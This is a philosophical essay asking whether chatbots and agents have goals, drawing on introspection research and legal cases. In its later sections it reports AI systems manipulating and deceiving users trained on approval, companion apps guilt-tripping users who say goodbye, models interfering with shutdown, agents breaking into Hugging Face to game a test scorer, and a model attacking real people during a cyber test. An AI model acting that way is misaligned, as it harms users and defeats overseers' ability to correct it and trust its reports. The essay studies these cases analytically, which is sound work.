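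Someone who accepts the argument could reply that neither the thermostat nor the bacterium is an agent. That is easy to accept for the thermostat, but several accounts of minimal agency include the bacterium or creatures like it. In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), Tyler Burge argues that agency is older than perception, and counts the coordinated swimming of single-celled organisms as something the whole organism does. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions. An agent must maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, be a source of change in how it interacts with them, and regulate that interaction by norms of its own. A bacterium swimming towards what it needs to survive can meet all three, while a thermostat can't, because someone else chose its target temperature. A cell can maintain itself without representing itself,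 since it builds its own membrane without needing a model of it.

Accounts of artificial agency don't make a self-model a general requirement either. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, argues that systems that learn from rewards meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks systems that also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can act for reasons, in a sense. Searching ahead does require a kind of self-model, since the system has to represent its own options, but this self-model may be very simple. A chess program needs to represent little more about itself than which colour it is playing.

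Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile of five features: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) likewise reject a single threshold and want to study separate aspects of a chatbot's agency without assuming that all agency looks like an adult human's. Philosophers of action mostly study people who know what they are doing and why, and Ferrero, in *Action*, describes such cases as distinctive of adult humans. A self-model requirement based on those cases is plausible for them, but there is no good reason to extend it to bacteria or program B.

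It is even easier to find programs that describe themselves without pursuing any goal by doing so. A quine, for example, is a program whose only output is an exact copy of its own code. In its editing mode, ELIZA displays its rules on request, and those rules are a more accurate account of its replies than most people could give of their own conversation.

### A robot that learned its own shape

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a robot that used a self-model to pursue a goal. Their *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006) describes a four-legged machine with eight motorised joints, which had to work out how its parts fitted together.

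The robot first made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its program then generated several models of the body that could explain the readings, and chose a new movement for which their predictions differed. The result helped to show which models were wrong. After several rounds, the program used the best model to find a way of moving forward in simulation, then tried it on the real robot. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the readings stopped matching the model, so the program revised the model and found a different gait.

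The experimenters gave the robot the goal of moving forward, and that goal stayed the same throughout. The self-model let the robot keep pursuing it after an injury that nobody had described to it. A robot with one fixed gait and no self-model could have been built for the same purpose, but after the injury it would have kept using a gait that relied on the missing limb. The self-model therefore helped the robot reach a goal it would have had anyway.

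### What ELIZA would gain

If someone added facts about ELIZA to its script, with rules for using them to answer questions, ELIZA would correctly answer "Are you a machine?" It would describe itself better, but it would still do nothing differently when its replies failed.

A self-model would be more useful to program B if B shared a website with program A, which always uses opening X, and their common log didn't show which program started each conversation. Suppose X still keeps 60% of users past ten turns and Y keeps 40%. If A started half of the conversations that B credits to Y, B will record 50% for Y. The gap between the openings shrinks from 20 points to 10, so B needs about four times as many conversations to detect it reliably. Labelling B's own conversations would fix this. B now needs the label, as Perry needed the thought "I", because there is more than one candidate.

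Intentions depend on self-models more than goals do. Someone who intends to do something has to keep track of that decision so that later plans fit around it. ELIZA's delayed question about the boyfriend looks a little like this, except that ELIZA asks it even if the user has already explained everything about him. A program that intended to return to the subject would represent that plan as its own, detect that the user had already answered, and drop the plan.

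Responsibility usually also requires a representation of one's own reasons. When we hold someone responsible, we ask why she did it, and we expect thinking about the answer to affect what she does next. She need not have this self-knowledge when she acts. We also blame a driver who never noticed how fast he was going, because he could have noticed and slowed down. ELIZA could print a good reason from a template, but doing so would not change its next conversation.

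### How people know their own goals

Dennett thought that intelligent beings could not avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his remark that if such beings observe, theorise, predict and communicate, "they view themselves as intentional systems". The post extends this to self-knowledge, suggesting that one part of the mind attributes goals to the whole, much as it would to another person.

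People sometimes explain their own behavior as an outsider might. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. Shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings, for instance, tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses these experiments alongside similar findings about language models. When experimenters planted hints to the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their written reasoning.

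If people learn their goals partly by interpreting themselves, the goals must usually exist first, which counts against making self-knowledge a condition of having goals. But a self-model may also create some goals. Velleman points out that thinking of oneself as someone who hopes to cure cancer can help make one such a person.

### Whether language models can describe what they have learned

With language models, experimenters can separate having a preference from knowing about it by training a preference into a model and then asking the model about it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

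Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each feature. The weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with those that best explained its choices, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.10 before the training on choices, so common sense about flats explains little of the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

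Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, showed that the choices can come well before the self-knowledge. They gave the same kind of training to Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights are public, and tested it at two points:

| Point in training | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
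| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point, the model already chose consistently by preferences it could barely describe. Its reports became accurate as the training on choices continued, although nobody trained it to describe its preferences. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting. Atkinson and colleagues found that the preference information moved to earlier layers of the network during training, and suggest that existing mechanisms for putting information into words could then access it. In 32 matched pairs of models, choosing and reporting also relied on more similar parts of the network in the models that reported accurately.

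This is good evidence that a system can act on a preference before it can report it. But the preferences belonged to fictional characters, so the experiment doesn't show that the model wanted anything for itself.

Models do much worse when asked about their ordinary behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 model set-ups predict how they would behave in nine tests, one of which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28. Other models' predictions about *themselves* matched a given model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5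 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves.

The models seem to have been drawing on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Asking about "you" did change the answers in one respect, since models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that particular behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

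These results are compatible with the earlier ones. A model can't infer random preferences from general knowledge, so any accurate reports of them must come from the training. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that one very small adjustment to a network was enough for a model to describe the behaviour it had just acquired. But a model that can describe one trained habit can't necessarily describe all its others.

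A model's answers can also describe goals that nobody gave it. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked an ordinary model 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives and training. Four of its answers were false confessions, including one to having a hidden objective.

### Planted thoughts

Other experiments test models' reports of their current internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models as they processed a word such as "dust", and subtracted their average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to a model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought".

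At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected an added thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no added thought, it never reported one. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. To check that the added patterns didn't simply make the model say yes, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions to which the answer was no. He calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that a model may invent the other details it gives, such as how the thought feels.

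In another experiment, Lindsey made "bread" Claude's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. When he also planted the pattern for "bread" in Claude's internal activity before the reply, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Planting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. Claude was therefore using its earlier internal activity to decide whether a word was its own, which ELIZA cannot do.

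Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation for the planted-thought results. A model might detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. They could not test Lindsey's models, so they used open ones. Two of these matched his basic result but also often classified the obsessive prompts as planted thoughts. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not tell manipulated prompts from planted thoughts.

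They also argue that no success rate could settle the question by itself. A fixed rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and it would often be right. PARRY could have printed "I am afraid" whenever its fear variable was high. Such a report depends on the state it describes, but nothing in the program represents that state *as* its own. To find out whether a language model represents its states as its own, researchers would have to look at how it produces its reports.

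A model's denial is no more reliable. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had planted a concept, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting one. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported planted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers about which of nine concepts they had planted carried 1.05 bits of information, up from 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take about 3.2 bits.

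In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers planted a state associated with pain in a model and asked the model about it. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable where the network formed its answer, but the model reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The researchers could train the model to name the state without error, so the information needed to report it was available even though the model didn't otherwise do so.

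## Attributing intentions to deployed language models

A language model's reports about itself can't settle what goals it has, because they may include false claims of having a goal or false denials of being in some state. Its behavior and training are better evidence, and there is much more of this evidence than there was for ELIZA. But it is often unclear which part of a product would have the goal, and a single action is usually consistent with several motives.

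### What current systems have that ELIZA lacked

Developers build a chatbot's language model by training a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then adjusting it so that people rate its replies more highly. By contrast, ELIZA's templates changed only when someone edited them by hand.

A current chatbot also responds to the whole conversation. Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?* that the chat program stores the history, up to a limit, and feeds all of it back to the model with each new message. The model can therefore respond to a contradiction between two messages, which DOCTOR would miss.

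Other features depend on the product. Frankish mentions Replika, a companion app that collects information about each user and adjusts its replies accordingly. Products that let the model use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, are usually called agents.

| | ELIZA | Chatbot without tools or saved memory | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shaped it before release | Weizenbaum's choices | Text, then people's ratings | The same, often with training on completed tasks |
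| What it responds to | The latest line and a queue of "my" sentences | The conversation so far | The conversation, files and results from its tools |
| How it can learn that something worked | It can't | The user says so | It can often check |
| What changes its rules after release | Someone edits the script | The developer retrains it | The developer retrains it |

Most models' weights stay fixed while people use them, as program C's opening did after its tuning ended. Frankish credits Anna Strasser with observing that a model in training resembles an animal that learns by trial and error, while a released model has only "frozen intelligence". But a model with fixed weights can still correct itself during a task by responding to whether its attempts succeed. When a coding agent's repair fails a test, the error message becomes part of the agent's input, and the agent tries a different repair.

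Deployed systems also differ in how they plan. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and some products, such as the companion "Day", use a separate model for planning. A written plan is useful evidence of a goal if changing the plan changes what the system does next.

### Whose goal it would be

Suppose a phone company runs a support chatbot called Sam and instructs it to stop customers from cancelling. A customer asks to cancel, and Sam offers her a discount. She refuses, and Sam offers a larger one. Something here seems to have the goal of keeping her as a customer. It could be the trained network, the character, the running agent or the company.

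The network is a file of weights that many other products may share. It has no lasting goal of keeping customers, since it would probably help people cancel if a consumer group instructed it to. Sam is a cheerful employee character whose lines the network writes, and he wants to keep the customer much as Macbeth wants the crown. The running agent is the network plus its instructions, the conversation and any tools. It raised the offer because the smaller one had failed. The company wants the revenue and will rewrite the instructions if too many people leave, like the clinic manager who revised ELIZA's opening every Friday.

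We can partly separate these candidates by changing one part at a time. If a different network haggles in the same way under the same instructions, the instructions explain the haggling. If the haggling continues after the company deletes the instructions, the network probably learned it in training.

Frankish, discussing a similar choice, rules out the model as an abstract type, such as GPT-4 in general, because abstract things don't cause anything. He assumes that the system is a physical copy on a server, but allows that there may be a case for counting each chat session separately. For Sam, counting each session separately seems right, since the goal lasts only as long as the instructions remain in the input.

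### Many beliefs and one desire

The most generous position applies Dennett's intentional stance directly. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (Angelou, 2024) argues that this stance is the best tool we have for explaining what language models do. Nobody can predict a reply from the physics of the hardware. The design stance helps little, because developers train the model to find solutions to tasks instead of writing the solutions into it. Angelou thinks this is more like raising a child than building a tool. On this account, a model gets its beliefs from its training text, and its goal is whatever task someone gives it. Its broader goal is to model text, as the broader goal of humans is to reproduce.

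Angelou also points out that researchers already describe models in terms of what they know and aim at. This is weak evidence that the descriptions are true, since people spoke of ELIZA in the same way. It matters more whether the descriptions help predict what the models do.

Frankish tested this by asking ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that he had not been in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride had also been in Berdychiv. When asked where a woman called Sally should go to see where Balzac, her favourite author, had married, it again named Berdychiv. The questions differ in wording and subject, but anyone who believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv would answer them all this way. Bennett's unity condition requires this kind of grouping, which DOCTOR's replies lacked.

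The predictions sometimes fail. In another trial, ChatGPT said the wedding was in Paris. One reader of Angelou's essay objected that such "shocking gaps" still make models less predictable than people or animals. Another pointed out that we already expect different things of a thermostat that "wants" a warm room and a person who does. Nobody expects the thermostat to make long-term plans. We will have to learn from experience what to expect of a language model that "wants" something, so the word is less useful for prediction at first than it seems. For example, saying that Sam wants to keep a customer doesn't imply that Sam will miss her.

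Frankish accepts that language models have millions of beliefs in Dennett's sense, but he credits them with only one basic desire. Under Dennett's rule, we attribute desires to a system based on its needs. People need to cooperate to survive, so they want to inform, warn and persuade each other. A language model has no needs, and Frankish sees no way it could benefit from informing anyone.

Frankish compares a language model to a chess computer, which doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time. The simplest explanation of the computer's moves is that it wants to play chess. He proposes that a language model wants to play the "chat game", in which a player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply cooperatively by human standards. Replies should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, although instructions can change these rules for a session, for instance by asking for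 fiction or verse. In his view, everything else the model wants, such as to print a particular sentence, is a means to playing. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they believe a great deal and want almost nothing.

Frankish argues that saying a model wants only to predict the next word would let us predict very little, because we would also have to attribute to it detailed beliefs about which word follows which. He adds that if we looked only at people's words, it might be good enough to describe them as just playing the chat game. We attribute more desires to people because their words fit into a much larger pattern of other behaviour.

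That reply works less well for an agent with tools, whose words can also be connected to other behaviour, such as editing files, sending messages and checking the results. Saying that a coding agent is trying to make a test pass explains why it runs the test again after a repair, and the chat game doesn't explain this. The rule about instructions weakens Frankish's conclusion further. If the company instructs Sam to keep customers, then playing this session's game well includes keeping customers. We will predict the same offers whether we say that the running agent wants to keep customers or that it wants to play a game with that objective.

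His argument from needs is stronger against goals that would outlast the session. The network's survival and welfare don't depend on whether the customer stays. But training can direct a system toward results that don't benefit it, as it directs a chess program toward winning, so a lack of needs doesn't show that a system lacks goals.

### Playing a character

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, which lets us use ordinary words such as "wants" about the character without applying them to the network.

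Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who plays it thinks of an object and answers questions about that object. A chatbot may give equally sensible answers without having settled on an object. If the user asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Similarly, Shanahan and colleagues hold that a model starts with many possible characters and that the conversation narrows them down. On this view, a chatbot that begs a user not to switch it off is continuing a kind of story that is common in human writing.

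They did not think this made such behaviour safe. A chatbot that can send email may send real emails while playing a character who will do anything to survive.

An actor has goals apart from the character's, such as getting paid, but it is unclear whether a language model has any equivalent. If it doesn't, the character's goals may be the best guide to what the running agent will do, especially if developers have trained the network to play the same assistant in almost every conversation. Role-play would then explain where the goals came from, but wouldn't show that the running agent lacks them.

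A related proposal is to say that a chatbot shows "goal-like" or "deception-like" behaviour. The suffix is meant to remind readers that a model completes patterns in text, and that an apparent goal may have come from a prompt or the training data. On this view, goal-like behaviour still matters because it can have nearly the same effects as a goal, and safety work has to deal with those effects.

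Critics asked when we could drop the suffix "-like". We say that a bird laid an egg and that a computer made a calculation, not that they exhibited egg-laying-like or calculation-like behaviour. If the behaviour had to originate with the system, calculators wouldn't calculate, because people designed them to. Under the proposal's revised rule, we can drop the suffix only if the system has a proven capacity for what the word implies. For deception, this would mean representing the truth and choosing to output something less truthful. One critic replied that leading models already meet this condition, since researchers have found cases where a model's internal states contain the right answer but it outputs a different one.

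The suffix "-like" also obscures an easily tested distinction. Programs A and B would both show goal-like behaviour, but only B changes its opening when that opening stops working. Saying what each program responds to is more informative.

### Agency as something people grant

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people grant to one another, and sometimes to things, and that it varies with the observer and the setting. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for agency inside a system. In their view, it also makes no sense to say that AI models are becoming "more agentic", because agency isn't a quantity that a model has.

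Timaite and Castelle describe agency along two dimensions taken from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman. *Flexibility* means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. *Accountability* means that others can praise or blame the agent, and that it has duties and a right to act. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included some flexibility, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability.

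They worry that companies will describe their products as agents so that the products get the blame for failures. They also suggest that users ask themselves whether they would blame an agent for a mistake, although it can't learn from the blame, or give it a present and expect something in return. If these ideas sound absurd, they argue, we haven't really granted the system agency.

This is a good reason to distrust a company that says its chatbot acted alone. But something can have goals without being accountable for what it does. Bennett's hungry animal has goals, for example, and we don't hold it to any duties. Whether Sam raises its offer after a refusal doesn't depend on whether anyone would blame it, and two people who disagree about Sam's status could still agree about what it will do.

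Timaite and Castelle also criticize experiments on deception by language models. In some, researchers prompt the model to want a certain result, then report that the model deceived someone to get it. Timaite and Castelle object that such a prompt treats the model as an agent before the experiment has begun. Their objection doesn't apply to experiments in which nobody tells the model what to want.

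### Training on approval

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it said it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* argues that ChatGPT's sentences in this exchange had their ordinary meaning and were false, whether or not ChatGPT intended anything by them. On this view, words get their meaning from the conventions of a language, so a chatbot can produce a meaningful sentence without having a mind. A chatbot's sentence "I want to help you" is therefore meaningful but is not itself evidence that the chatbot wants anything.

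Training is a plausible cause of the flattery. Developers adjust models towards replies that people prefer, and people often prefer a reply that supports their mistake to one that corrects it. Unlike ELIZA's editing mode, this training provides a signal of success and a procedure for acting on it, though success here means only that someone approved of the reply.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, a model would tell a user that a failed booking had succeeded, because the user gave feedback before finding out.

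In some runs, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour this. If half of all users approve of an honest reply, while 90% of vulnerable users but only 10% of the others approve of a manipulative one, a model gets the most approval by manipulating only the vulnerable users.

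| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 50% |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 10 = 11.6% |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 50 = 50.8% |

Program B would never learn the third policy, because it keeps one record for each opening and can't tell users apart. A language model can learn it by using what users write to distinguish between them. The policy raises the overall approval rate by less than one percentage point, so someone who watched only that rate, or read a few ordinary conversations, would probably miss the change.

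Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation by mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

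Training rewarded the model for winning approval, so it may now aim at approval, or it may have learned a habit of saying what used to win approval from people who sound vulnerable. One could test this with users who sound just as vulnerable but say early in the conversation that they value blunt advice. If the model aims at approval, it should become blunt with them, but if it learned a habit, it would respond as it did before.

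### How companion apps respond to "goodbye"

Unlike DOCTOR, some companion apps treat a farewell as a special case. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined replies to 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. About four in ten replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that the user would miss something.

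De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. The tactics increased engagement after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app.

These apps respond differently when a conversation is about to end, and the response tends to prolong it, so by the test that DOCTOR failed, they appear to be trying to keep people talking. But the audit can't show what produced the replies. A company may have written instructions to discourage people from leaving, or trained its model on how long people stay. The model may also have learned the tactics from human writing, which includes many characters who plead with someone not to go.

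These explanations place the goal in different parts of the product, and each can be tested. If the pleading comes from the company's instructions, removing them should stop it. If it comes from training on engagement, a version of the model from before that training should plead less. If it belongs to a character, the same model should plead when it plays a clingy lover but not when it plays a librarian. Flourish, a wellness app that De Freitas and colleagues examined, used none of the tactics, so building a companion app doesn't inevitably produce them.

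### Changing one fact

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. They thought the earlier researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into animals, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. One chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to be combining signs into sentences. Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, later studied the recordings and found that Nim was largely imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

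Timaite and Castelle summarise the warning that researchers too readily assume that a model's written reasoning shows its inner reasoning, that it can know it is being tested, and that it can mislead people intentionally. A striking transcript is not enough to establish any of these. But researchers who study language models have an advantage over Terrace because they can run the same situation many times, change one fact, and see whether the behaviour changes as it should if the model had the supposed motive.

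In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that their computer might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation, but others disputed that interpretation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they reported that the models' reasoning was mostly about completing the task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped, even in o3, the OpenAI model best known for it.

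Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on the original experiments, replied with *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested more models and many more wordings. Clearer instructions usually reduced interference with shutdown, but some models still interfered when explicitly told not to, up to 97% of the time in one condition. Models also interfered more when told they would never run again after the shutdown.

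Both sides had clarified the models' instructions, which should stop the interference if it comes only from misunderstanding. For o3, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's wording did stop it. The later results show that misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation for every model, but they don't establish self-preservation either. Schlatter and colleagues themselves describe the models as interfering to complete a task, and a model doesn't need to value its existence to treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

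The effect of the phrase "never run again" is the best evidence for self-preservation, since permanence makes no difference to whether the present problems get finished. But Shanahan's account also predicts this effect, because a machine facing permanent shutdown is a familiar character in fiction. Researchers could test further by announcing the shutdown after the last problem. A model whose only goal was to finish the problems should then allow it. To separate self-preservation from role-play, they could describe the same permanent shutdown in dull technical language unlike that of fiction.

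o3's compliance also does not show that it had no tendency to preserve itself. A person who wants to stay at a party may still leave at once when the host clearly asks. The result shows that a clear instruction outweighed any such tendency in that situation.

### Two inquiries into motive

In 2026, researchers had to investigate motives after real incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

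The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, but they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. Many had come to believe that the scorer would reject an answer reached by an unintended route. That belief would have given an agent a reason to continue after it had the answer, which a desire only to steal the answer would not have done.

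The agents' written reasoning and their messages to each other supported this conclusion. The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed to try to hide from humans. This counts against the idea that they were carrying out a secret plan against the people running the test, though it doesn't make their actions less harmful.

The inquiry had serious limits. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and concentrated on one week of activity, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and the causes of the behaviour were outside their agreed scope. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to read the transcripts, and noticed that it sometimes described malicious acts too charitably. Most importantly, although their account of the motive is the best explanation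 of the record, they could not test it by telling the main model that the scorer accepted any correct answer, however obtained, and seeing whether it still went on.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, could run such tests after an incident of its own. In July it had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

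At first it was unclear whether the model had realised that these people were real. In August, the UK's AISI said its analysis "so far presents a mixed picture" (quoted in Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*). By October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues had recreated the situation in simulation, replayed it, and questioned the model about it (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

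In the replays, as in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues judged its arguments for this to be invalid. If the model attacked because it believed the target was simulated, telling it otherwise should have made attacks rarer. But UK AISI reports that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

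Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is fairly good evidence against the explanation that it was willing to attack only because it didn't believe what they told it and thought it was in a simulation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because experiments on self-knowledge have shown that a model's answer to a direct question can differ from what guides it during a task.

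The results also don't show that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt anyone. Hurting the target would not in itself have brought the model closer to the data. Everything the researchers found fits the more modest description that the running agent was pursuing the data and didn't give the prospect of harming someone enough weight to stop. Researchers could test this by adding an easy, permitted route to the data. An agent that wanted only the data should usually take that route, while one that wanted to cause harm would still attack.

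Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real. Otherwise a bad argument that the model was in a simulation could excuse any action.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their responses also stated more often that they were being tested. The models may have become more reluctant to harm people, or better at recognising an experiment. To find out which, researchers would need scenarios that the models can't distinguish from real work, because changing a detail in the prompt tests a motive only if the model treats that detail as true.

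## Intent in law when a program misleads people

Unlike researchers, a court cannot wait for a better experiment to establish a model's motive. Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. An American public figure who sues for defamation, for instance, has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If a program without intentions produced the statement, there may be no such speaker. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that such rules could let people use harmful AI programs without liability.

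Lawmakers and courts can avoid that result by looking for the intention in the person who uses the program, banning certain effects regardless of what anyone intended, or treating the program's conduct as if it were intentional.

### California's bot law

Under the California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018), the intention that counts belongs to the person using the bot. The test is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*. A person breaks the law by using a bot to communicate with someone in California online if he or she:

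- intends "to mislead the other person about its artificial identity",
- does so in order to knowingly deceive them about what the communication contains, and
- wants this to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Under California's bot law, anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that a bot is a bot is not liable. The "person" can be a company, since the definition in a California State Assembly committee document includes legal entities. A bot is an automated account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", according to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). This would exclude paid staff typing under invented names. ELIZA would count if someone gave it an account, because the definition doesn't require a program to have goals or understand anything.

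The test is narrow because it requires an intention to mislead people about both who is writing and what the message contains. A shop that calls its bot Anna to seem friendly, but programs it to give only true answers, seems to be within the law. So does a shop whose bot says it is a bot and then gives false information about the stock, though the shop may be breaking other laws. Customers can't sue under SB 1001, according to the legal publisher Mondaq, but may try suing under California's unfair competition law. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a bill to amend SB 1001 stalled in committee in August 2025.

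### Ashley Madison's fake profiles

Before SB 1001 existed, Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, ran the sort of scheme the law describes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the site's owners in December 2016. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes 28,417 "engager profiles" on the site in 2014, all but three of them female. Staff had made them from the details and photographs of members who had been inactive for at least a year. The profiles sent "winks", automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits in their accounts. Members could receive winks for free but had to pay to send messages. They could not tell fake profiles from real ones, and many paid to write to a fake one.

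The automated messages were even simpler than ELIZA's. Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* reproduces opening lines from code that hackers leaked in 2015, including "hi", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". The program also recorded when it had last contacted each man.

In one respect, though, the bots were more like a thermostat than like ELIZA. They wrote to men who had no credits, and their messages tended to make those men buy credits, which made them ineligible for more such messages. But the program picked its opening lines at random, so a line that failed was just as likely to be used again.

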